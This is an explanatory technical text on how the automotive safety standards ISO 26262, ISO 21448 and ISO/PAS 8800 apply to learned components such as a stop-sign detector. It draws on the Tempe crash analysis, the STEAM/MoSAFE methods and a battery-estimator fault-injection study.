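| Unit testing (5) | Interface and resource tests carry over; fault injection depends on the type of model; requirements-based tests reach only as far as the specification; comparing a design model with its code does not apply |
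| Unit verification (8) | Walk-through and inspection need a model that people can interpret; most of the others need adapting |
| Structural coverage (3) | Not directly applicable to networks; similar measures could replace them |
| Coding guidelines (8) | Not directly relevant, though three could make a model easier to interpret |
| Unit design principles (10) | Not applicable, because they assume conventional program code |

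They trace most of the difficulty to two obstacles: nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian or a stop sign, and people cannot read a neural network. To estimate the effect of each, they calculated a score for each ASIL a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

C(m) is 1 if method m still works despite the obstacle and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

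| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A stop-sign detector faces both obstacles, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, can be used on it. These figures count methods, not the faults they would find. They still show that an unreadable network limits testing far less than it limits reviews, and that testing is much less useful when nobody can say what the right output is.

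Salay and Czarnecki propose to regain some of this ground. Developers should first ask whether they need learning at all. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is a requirement that a programmer can specify completely and meet with radar or laser sensors, so it should go to ordinary code. Where learning is necessary, developers should write the strongest partial specification they can. One form is an invariant, a change g to the image I that must leave the output F unchanged:

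F(g(I)) = F(I)

Developers can specify rules for how a network should behave, for example that moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right should not affect whether the network recognises the pedestrian. Unlike a labelled image, such a rule covers an unlimited number of inputs. Developers can use it in training, in tests and in a monitor in the car. They should also specify the data set and check why the network passed or failed a test, since it may have given the right answer for the wrong reason.

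The proposal also allows the learned component a maximum error rate, derived from its safety requirements and their ASIL. This departs considerably from Part 6, which has no such rate for software. Good working practice can show that the script and the conversion code are correct, but it cannot eliminate missed signs.

### Why code coverage says little about weights

Part 6 lists three measures of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage measures whether each decision went both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter and measures whether each condition within a decision has been shown to change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if there is a stop sign and the car is moving", the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the car brakes.

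These measures help with ordinary software because different situations run different lines of code. If no test has reached the code for a sign partly hidden by a tree, coverage shows the gap. A network's program, by contrast, consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and they run in full for every image. The main decision in the code is whether a value is negative and should be set to zero. One image produces many thousands of values, some negative and some positive, so it exercises both outcomes. A single photograph can therefore produce 100% statement and branch coverage of the network code, even if the weights are random numbers and the network cannot recognise anything.

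Salay and Czarnecki mention substitutes for code coverage in neural networks. Neuron coverage counts the neurons that at least one test image has activated, and other researchers have adapted MC/DC to networks. These measures depend on the weights and can reveal parts of the network that the tests have not activated. But a network responds to combinations of neurons. A handful of images may be enough to activate each of a thousand neurons once, while those neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations. High neuron coverage also does not show that any of the outputs were correct. Salay and Czarnecki consider branch coverage and MC/DC directly applicable to decision trees, which are learned models made of explicit yes-or-no questions.

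Coverage would not have exposed the colour swap even in hand-written code. The faulty routine has no branches and runs on every frame, so the first test covers it completely.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Radlak and colleagues note that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using artificial intelligence in safety-related systems. ISO/PAS 8800 instead tailors or extends the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 to address risks from malfunctioning AI systems. Under ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 is sufficient without additions for some AI technology.

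Annex C contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, like the one Salay and Czarnecki did on the 2011 edition. It is about seven pages long and is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

Annex F, also informative, deals with identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. Many of the methods in Part 6 apply to units, so a developer first has to decide what a unit is. It could be the whole network, one layer or the library routine that calculates a layer. Salay and colleagues assumed that learning would stay within single units of a programmed architecture. They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because any units inside such a network emerge from training and may change arbitrarily when developers retrain it. Radlak and colleagues think it is a mistake to start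 at the unit level and would include machine learning in the safety work from the concept phase onwards.

Clause 15 has separate subclauses on confidence in development frameworks, confidence in the software tools used for AI models, and principles for training and evaluation. Part 8 of ISO 26262 already covers the qualification of software tools, but a framework can be both a tool and part of the product. The part that calculates the weights stays in the developer's data centre, and a fault there reaches the car only through the weights. The part that runs the network may be installed in the car, where a fault such as the softmax overflow acts directly. For each part, a developer would need to determine whether a fault could affect the detector and which later check would reveal it. According to the ISO scope statement, the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves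 use AI methods, such as a program that labels images automatically.

An argument from process also requires companies to follow the process. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers about ISO/PAS 8800. Some of them knew of the document, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for conforming to it. Interviewees also said that the burden of verification leads to shortcuts. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is. The thesis explains that late checks are especially expensive in machine learning because a team that discovers a problem after training may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again.

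## Functional insufficiencies as ISO 21448 defines them

ISO 21448 covers cases such as a detector that misses stop signs in heavy rain even though its code is correct. The standard applies to functions that depend on a correct picture of the surroundings, from emergency braking to cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Its introduction lists causes of danger in fault-free systems, such as an inability to perceive the environment correctly, and describes them as particularly relevant to machine learning (ISO, 2022).

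Systems without learned components can have the same problem. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the concepts to a trajectory planner based on model predictive control, a classical optimisation method. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is the standard's subject and its usual nickname.)

### Specification and performance

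An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. In one ISO example, an adaptive cruise control's specification of the following distance is incomplete, so the car drives too close to the one in front. In another, the specification omits an uncommon road sign. The term also covers requirements that engineers derive from safety analyses, even if their company doesn't call them a specification.

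A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour under the same condition. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, sensor range and actuation. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) add the example of an object detector that finds too few obstacles.

Suppose a car needs to detect stop signs at 80 metres to brake comfortably. If the engineers required only 50 metres, a detector that reliably achieves 50 has an insufficiency of specification. If they required 80 and the detector achieves only 50 in poor light, it has a performance insufficiency. The car brakes late in both cases, but in the first case a better detector that meets the 50-metre requirement might still detect signs too late.

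Both definitions require a contribution to hazardous behaviour. A network that confuses two kinds of parking sign may have no functional insufficiency if the car's behaviour never depends on the difference. Until engineers have established the contribution, ISO uses the term "potential" functional insufficiency.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises these definitions as circular. ISO 21448 has no separate entry for hazardous behaviour and explains it through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which it defines in terms of hazardous behaviour. The criticism is fair, but engineers can avoid the circularity by first deciding which behaviour of the car would be dangerous, such as entering a junction without stopping, and then looking for its causes.

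### From the rain to the collision

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle and brakes hard. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception.

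When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, that element produces an output insufficiency. This, alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements, may cause hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, which creates a hazard. ISO adapted its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a car can present a hazard even when nothing in it has malfunctioned. Harm follows only if the surroundings make it possible and nobody gains control in time.

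In the heavy-rain case, the performance insufficiency is the detector's low detection rate in rainy images. The triggering condition includes both the rain and the stop sign, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object as part of the condition, along with the weather or an unusual appearance. The output insufficiency is a list of boxes with none for the stop sign. As a result, the planning software does not brake the car, which enters the junction without stopping. This is the hazardous behaviour. It causes no harm if the junction is empty, but if a lorry is crossing, the car is in a hazardous event, and people may be hurt unless one of the drivers reacts.

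There may also be an insufficiency of specification. Perhaps nobody specified how much rain the function must handle, or perhaps the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work, includes downpours too heavy for any camera to make out a sign.

People can contribute to the chain in two ways. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car drives through a stop sign, the driver has committed what ISO calls direct misuse, which can be a triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising the car is indirect misuse, which leaves nobody to brake if the detector misses something but doesn't cause the miss. The definitions of both kinds of insufficiency therefore also include an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. For example, a driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect closed eyes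 can itself have a functional insufficiency.

### A camera and a radar

ISO calls an element's functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered. It is multiple-point if, once triggered, it causes such behaviour only in combination with functional insufficiencies of other elements. The same insufficiency can be either, depending on the architecture.

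Suppose an emergency-braking function uses a camera and a radar to detect stopped vehicles. The camera's network sometimes misses a white trailer against a bright sky, and the radar software sometimes discards the echo of a stationary object. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a vehicle, the camera's weakness is multiple-point, because the car fails to brake only when the radar also misses the trailer. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect a vehicle, the same weakness becomes single-point, but a false alarm from one sensor no longer causes needless braking.

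If the camera misses one such trailer in 100 and the radar misses one in 20, a car that brakes when either sensor detects the trailer should miss one in 2,000, provided the misses are independent. Heavy spray could degrade both sensors at once, and the real miss rate would then be higher.

Adding a radar would leave the detector's weakness in rain a single-point insufficiency, because radar cannot read a stop sign. Adding a map that marks the sign could make the weakness multiple-point, because the car would then run the sign only if the detector missed it and the map was also wrong or out of date.

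### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

A clearly visible stop sign on a dry day belongs in area 1. The rainy approach starts in area 3 if nobody has tried it, and moves to area 2 when a test reveals the problem. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes hazards as moving from area 3 to area 2 when they are identified, and from area 2 to area 1 when they are mitigated. A good test campaign may therefore enlarge area 2 at first.

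The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out. One hazardous scenario that occurs on every commute can be worse than a thousand that almost never occur. Engineers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but supplies no metric for the size of the hazardous set. Koopman and Widen describe the aim as reducing Area 3 until no unreasonable risk remains, so it doesn't have to be empty.

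The work follows the order of the clauses. Engineers first specify the function, its ODD and its design (Clause 5). They identify the hazards, rate them by severity, exposure and controllability, and set acceptance criteria, in words or numbers, for tolerable remaining risk (Clause 6). Unless the severity or controllability rating is in the lowest class, they look for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each hazard and estimate whether the system's response is acceptable (Clause 7). They then plan the verification and validation (Clause 9), test the known scenarios (Clause 10) and search for unknown ones (Clause 11). They evaluate the results before release (Clause 12) and monitor for problems on the road afterwards (Clause 13). Clause 13 is new in the 2022 edition, which ISO has marked for revision, with a status date of October 2025.

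If the risk does not meet the criteria at any of these steps, the engineers modify the function under Clause 8. For the rain problem, they could retrain the detector with more rainy images, switch the function off in heavy rain, or have it hand control to the driver, if there is one. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis, because a retrained network may have new weaknesses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies a simplified version of this process to an emergency braking system that uses a learned pedestrian detector.

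*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* explains that ISO distinguishes how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the car is in a scenario where the hazard can cause harm, and that the two are generally not independent. For example, low sun may blind a camera during rush hour, when cross traffic is heavy. Multiplying the average frequency of low sun by the average frequency of cross traffic would then underestimate the risk.

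### What Annex D.2 adds on machine learning

Informative Annex D.2 in the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 is titled "Implications for machine learning" and is about six pages long. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, reports that section D.2.5 calls for an analysis of the off-line training process, which takes place before the network goes into the car, and that ISO 21448 directs engineers to look for potential functional insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in the measurement data used for it.

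For the stop-sign detector, this means examining which images the developers asked for, which they received and how they trained the network on them. Testing the finished network would show that it misses signs in rain, but might not show that the collection team worked only in summer.

Schmitt and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 and similar standards call for such analyses without prescribing specific techniques. They propose applying failure mode and effects analysis, a method from manufacturing, to eleven steps, from the request for data to feedback from the deployed model. At each step, a team lists what could go wrong and ranks each failure by multiplying ratings for its severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. One of their failure modes is data collection so slow that the seasons have changed by the time the model is trained, and they suggest specifying constraints such as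 precipitation in the data request. The method offers a practical way to apply Annex D.2, though its rankings depend on how accurate the team's ratings are. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces weaknesses in a trained model to unsuitable training data and changes in the environment, causes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers in more detail.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system, had approached at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. ISO had not yet published even the provisional version of ISO 21448, and the standard covers series-production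 vehicles, so its categories can be applied to the crash only in hindsight.

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
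| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned most classified objects a typical goal, such as continuing along a lane, but assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's observed speed to predict that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. The gap was therefore partial, but it fits the definition of an insufficiency of specification. A person crossing mid-block was part of the triggering condition.

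The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software switched between the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" and never classified her as a "pedestrian". This looks like a performance insufficiency, but it can't be cleanly separated from an insufficiency of specification, because the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to her crossing away from a crosswalk.

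The changing labels did so much damage because the software was designed to stop using an object's tracking history to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new, stationary object, although her successive positions showed her moving across the road. Since the software was following its design, this too is best described as an insufficiency of specification, in the element that predicts paths.

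The limits on emergency braking had a similar effect. The system braked at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increased its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the system suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, which Uber attributed to concern about false alarms. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

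Based on the recorded speeds, a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have let the car stop in time. It had nearly 50 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within both limits. When it predicted a collision at 1.2 seconds, it had just over 20 metres left and needed about 27, even if it had immediately braked as hard as permitted.

When Uber's system was in control, it also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so its system might have done worse in reality. But if a second system had worked, the weakness in Uber's perception would have been a multiple-point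 insufficiency.

Some factors in the crash belong to neither kind of functional insufficiency. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures, though that doesn't rule out every fault. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. Her distraction corresponds to indirect misuse, and the lack of effective protection against it could count as a functional insufficiency if that protection was part of the system. Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight also contributed, but they are not properties of the vehicle's function.

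Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history and to brake as hard as permitted even when it couldn't avoid a collision, and it left Volvo's system switched on. Uber claimed that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). If that is right, the changes moved this scenario from area 2 to area 1, but they reveal little about what remained in area 3.

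### Which weaknesses of a network count

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) examine five weaknesses of neural networks used for road perception. They use "insufficiency" for a harmful property of a trained network that is inherent to the technology. ISO's definition depends on whether a limitation contributes to hazardous behaviour under a triggering condition, so the five weaknesses have to be checked against it.

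Lack of generalisation means that a network performs badly in situations unlike its training data. It clearly qualifies as a functional insufficiency, and the detector's trouble with rain is an example. Lack of efficiency means that the network needs a lot of computing power and may produce its output too late for the car to brake. It should also qualify, since ISO mentions limited computing performance, although Pavlitska and colleagues do not list ISO 21448 as covering it. Lack of plausibility means that the network gives confident outputs that defy physics or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. It qualifies if such an output makes the car brake or swerve.

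ISO 21448 only partly covers lack of robustness, which is sensitivity to small changes in the input. If dirt on a stop sign makes the network miss the sign, that is a performance insufficiency. The hazard that Pavlitska and colleagues analyse comes from an attacker who crafts the input. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so ISO/SAE 21434 covers such attacks, even when they exploit the same weakness that the dirt exposes.

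Lack of explainability probably isn't a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Engineers' inability to interpret a network won't make a car run a stop sign, but it may keep them from finding out why the car did. Pavlitska and colleagues also say this weakness is not directly hazardous. In their security analysis, they rate the risks from poor generalisation and poor robustness as high and those from poor explainability and plausibility as medium. They acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts, so the ranking is a starting point for a manufacturer's own analysis.

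### How STEAM and MoSAFE refine the chain

In Tempe, the labels kept changing for more than four seconds, and no single wrong label caused the crash. ISO's chain has no term for such a sequence, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima supply one in STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. A hazardous error sequence is a series of errors over time that leads to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, such as every approach in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time. Hazardous behaviour patterns similarly describe classes of vehicle behaviour over time. Timing matters here too, because a brief loss of braking may be harmless if the car can brake harder afterwards.

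STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by their effects. A stationary car ahead affects both the camera image and whether a lack of braking does harm. Its colour affects only the image, and road friction affects only the outcome. Rain would affect both, because it blurs the image and makes the road slippery. Engineers can leave colour out when estimating severity and add it when looking for causes.

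MoSAFE, the accompanying method, starts with dangerous vehicle behaviour and works backwards through a model of the system to the error patterns that could cause it. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 1 metre per second squared to stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. If braking is interrupted, the car speeds up at 1 metre per second squared. Once the interruption ends, it can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared.

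Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to a speed v and lasts τ seconds. The car is then v²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. It covers vτ + τ²/2 metres during the interruption and needs another (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop, so it avoids a collision if:

vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 ≤ v²/2 + 5

The shortest interruption that can break this condition lasts 1.97 seconds and begins when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second, near the end of the approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the same minimum and calculate how severe a collision could be after longer interruptions. They use the ISO 26262 severity classes, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

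| Total interruption of braking | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | S3 |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima made the table deliberately cautious. One badly timed interruption is worse than several that add up to the same length. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can lead to an impact at the same speed. They also treat the whole impact speed as the change in the car's speed, although the change would be about half that if the two vehicles had equal mass.

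The result can be turned into a requirement for a detector. The undisturbed approach takes 150 steps of a tenth of a second each, and interrupting braking in fewer than 19 of them cannot cause a collision. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently and each miss interrupted braking for one step, braking would be interrupted for 7.5 steps on average. In heavy rain, however, the detector might miss the same object in many consecutive frames, which an average miss rate would not show. MoSAFE therefore limits how often a dangerous pattern of misses may occur during an approach. The limit of 19 steps applies only to this braking scenario, and a stop-sign detector would need a model of the junction and the crossing traffic.

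## How ISO/PAS 8800 sorts the errors of a learned component

A detector can miss more frames than its limit allows because of a flipped bit, a swapped colour channel or a shortage of rainy training images. ISO/PAS 8800 divides these causes between two older standards. According to its introduction, developers tailor or extend the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 to address risks from an AI system's malfunctioning behaviour, and extend the concepts and guidance of ISO 21448 to address risks from its functional insufficiencies. The flipped bit and the swapped channel therefore fall under ISO 26262, and the shortage of rainy images falls under ISO 21448.

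The engineers who work on the whole vehicle still do the hazard and risk analysis. The AI system's safety requirements come from the encompassing system, here the automated driving function. For example, the AI system might have to report any stop sign within 80 metres. ISO sets no general error rate for AI systems. It considers detailed requirements impossible because the applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

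### Which parts of an AI system the document covers

In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system is an element that contains one or more AI components, which can be the trained model or the processing before or after it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI system as a whole and the model inside it fall under ISO/PAS 8800. It adds that the rest of the vehicle function stays under ISO 26262, as does a hand-written routine that prepares the model's input, even though that routine is part of the AI system.

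For example, a review of only the routine that swaps the colour channels might miss the mismatch with the network's training images, so someone also has to assess the whole AI system.

A flipped bit in the weight memory is a hardware fault, but it affects the model, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Dividing the work by affected component doesn't conflict with dividing it by cause here, because ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to ISO 26262 for causes of this kind and adapts that standard where necessary.

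The scope also includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside system that detects objects for passing cars. A manufacturer would have to consider what its car does when the roadside system misses a lorry. The scope excludes how the operator develops that system, although ISO suggests using the document as a reference where no other guidance exists.

*AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives an early draft of the scope, which listed "functional insufficiencies, classic systematic faults and random hardware faults". The published scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The change from "faults" to "errors" suits a trained network, since a fault in the training script reaches the car only through the weights it spoiled. Developers still have to trace an error to its cause before they know which standard applies.

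### The chain from cause to unsafe output

Clause 6.7 covers this tracing. The free preview lists three subclauses, on a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes and classifying errors by their safety impact, but omits their text. Simon Burton developed a chain of this kind in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* and proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to such a model. The published clause may differ in detail from his version.

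Burton adapts the sequence of fault, error and failure to a trained network followed by a post-processing step. A cause in the training data or the model's architecture leaves the model with an insufficiency, which has no effect until an input triggers it. The model then produces an erroneous output. Post-processing may compensate for the error, for example by checking whether the output is plausible, repeating the calculation in another way, or suppressing outputs for images unlike the training data. If it doesn't compensate sufficiently, the AI system may act unsafely, and Burton counts only this unsafe action as a safety-related failure.

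Some of the causes he lists are less obvious than a shortage of rainy images. Ontological uncertainty means the developers don't know enough about what the car can encounter. For instance, they may never have heard of the folding stop signs on American school buses. Distributional shift means conditions change after training, such as when a country redesigns its signs.

In the heavy-rain example, the detector's post-processing code might keep a sign on its list for half a second after the last detection. This would cover a few missed frames, but it wouldn't help if the network missed the sign for two seconds or never detected it. Burton likewise distinguishes scattered errors, which a filter may remove, from consecutive errors, which can be harder to detect.

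Burton notes that faults in the hardware or software that runs the model can start a similar chain, and he leaves those faults to functional safety standards such as ISO 26262. The table shows the chain for all three versions of the missed stop sign.

| Step | Flipped bit | Swapped colours | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Particle strike | Routine copied from an older project | Too few rainy training images |
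| Flaw in the car | Altered weight | Wrong channel order | Poor generalisation to rain |
| Activated by | Images for which the weight matters | Images of red signs | A stop sign in heavy rain |
| Model output | No box for the sign | No box for the sign | No box for the sign |
| Standard to tailor or extend | ISO 26262 | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |

Because the model's output is the same in all three cases, a safeguard after the model, such as a map that marks the stop sign, can work against all of them. Preventing the error requires addressing its cause, with error-correcting memory, a better interface specification or more images of rain.

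Burton's model also suggests why developers would classify errors by their safety impact. A missed object may be harder to catch in post-processing than a false detection, because there is no bounding box to check, and it may also be more dangerous. Burton therefore suggests that developers might accept some scattered false detections in exchange for fewer misses. This could be a bad trade on a motorway, where a falsely detected stop sign might make a car brake hard in fast traffic.

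### Two rows of Burton's table

Burton applies the chain to a pedestrian detector in a table that matches classes of error with their causes and with possible measures. Two of its rows begin in the same way:

| | Incorrect classification | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Lack of generalisation | Lack of generalisation |
| Cause | Underspecification, scalable oversight | Underspecification, scalable oversight |
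| Measure at design time | Balanced training set | Balanced training set |
| Metric for that measure | Coverage of the ODD model | Coverage of the ODD model |
| Measure in operation | None | Comparison with sensor data |
| Metric for that measure | None | Diagnostic coverage |

Suppose the network classifies a person in a wheelchair as a cyclist. The cause is underspecification if the training data do not determine how the network should treat wheelchairs. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a learning system when people cannot feasibly check enough of its answers. Here, nobody can label every kind of pedestrian in every setting. A balanced training set counters both problems by including enough uncommon cases.

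To measure the balance, developers can divide the ODD into combinations of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and five ways for a person to move make 60 combinations, and a training set that includes images of 54 of them covers 90%. The developers then know which six to photograph next, but not whether the network has learned the other 54, and a person lying in the road may not appear in any of the 60. The row lists no measure in operation, so the developers have to deal with this error before the car is on the road.

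The second row adds a safeguard during operation. Burton's example uses radar data to find areas of the image where the network may have missed something. The metric is diagnostic coverage, which he borrows from functional safety and applies to the network's errors. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar comparison catches 90% of these misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 remains undetected.

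The borrowed term can mislead. Particles strike memory cells in much the same way in town and on a motorway, so a coverage figure for error-correcting memory should hold in both places. But a radar comparison might work well for an adult crossing an empty road and badly for a child beside a parked van, so its coverage depends on the mix of scenes. Burton therefore wants developers to argue separately for each class of error that such measures work. He also expresses the conditions for an acceptable system as inequalities between measured results and targets.

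Another row covers the case where the world has changed since training and the network reports objects that aren't there. Burton lists no design-time measure for this case and relies on detecting, in operation, inputs that differ from the training data.

### An engine controller that ISO 21448 does not cover

An engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance doesn't need a picture of the surroundings. ISO gives it as an example of a system that falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

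Suppose a network in an engine control unit sets the torque, and its developers trained it on drives near sea level. On a mountain pass, it commands more torque than the driver asked for, although its weights are intact and its code is correct. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 would include unwanted acceleration, but that standard's measures against hardware and coding faults probably wouldn't reveal that the training data lacked mountain drives. ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers apply the concepts of ISO 21448 to this problem, even though the control unit is outside the scope of ISO 21448.

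The combination of documents therefore depends on whether a function uses AI and whether its safety depends on a picture of the surroundings.

| Function | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written wheel-speed routine | Yes | No | No |
| Automated car's trajectory planner without AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engine control unit with AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned stop-sign detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |

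ISO/PAS 8800 applies only if engineers could foreseeably give the AI a safety requirement, either because it performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism. A network that recommends music to the driver normally has no such requirement.

### A learned estimate of battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues, of RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, worked through a case that needs ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Their system estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, meaning its remaining charge as a percentage of capacity. Traditional estimators use the charge that flows in and out, the battery's voltage at rest and physical models of its chemistry. Temperature, ageing and the rate of discharge complicate the estimate, but a neural network can learn their combined effects from data.

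If the estimate is too low, the car may go on charging a full battery. Overcharging can overheat the battery, decompose its electrolyte and, in extreme cases, start a thermal runaway, in which the battery's own reactions keep heating it. The most severe hazard in the study is gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor and start from the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors. The output can leave its permitted range, have a constant offset, oscillate, or stick at a value that looks valid. A learned estimator can also fail in these ways because its training data are poor or no longer represent the conditions in which the car operates.

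The design pairs the network with a simple monitor that uses no AI. The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. This arrangement, called a safety cage, lets engineers develop the monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262, which is much easier than doing the same for a network, and apply the ISO/PAS 8800 process to the network.

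This frees the network from its safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in all of the network's failure modes. The monitor in the study handles only some of them, so some safety requirements still apply to the network. Skoglund and colleagues identify three remaining concerns: the system must detect a stuck or oscillating estimate during operation, tests must compare the network's output with expected values to reveal offsets and stuck values, and the system must respond properly when a sensor reading is out of range.

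The experiment on the second concern used an existing recurrent network, a type designed for sequences. It calculates one charge percentage from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number, with one sign bit, 11 exponent bits and 52 fraction bits.

The researchers fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, which makes 372 combinations. They left out the first two bits because changing them could produce a number large enough to trigger an exception in the program. They then compared the n predictions from the corrupted data, p′ᵢ, with those from the original data, pᵢ, using the root mean squared error:

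RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ)²]

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by faults in the current and the temperature. Faults in the fraction bits mattered less and less towards the end of the number. The effect of a fault in an exponent bit depended on the value that the bit already had. Bits 3 to 10 were 1 in every reading, so fixing them at 1 changed nothing, while fixing one of the first of them at 0 reduced the reading to almost zero and caused large errors. (Skoglund and colleagues say that these bits are 1 for all values between 0 and 1, but this holds only from 0.125 upwards.)

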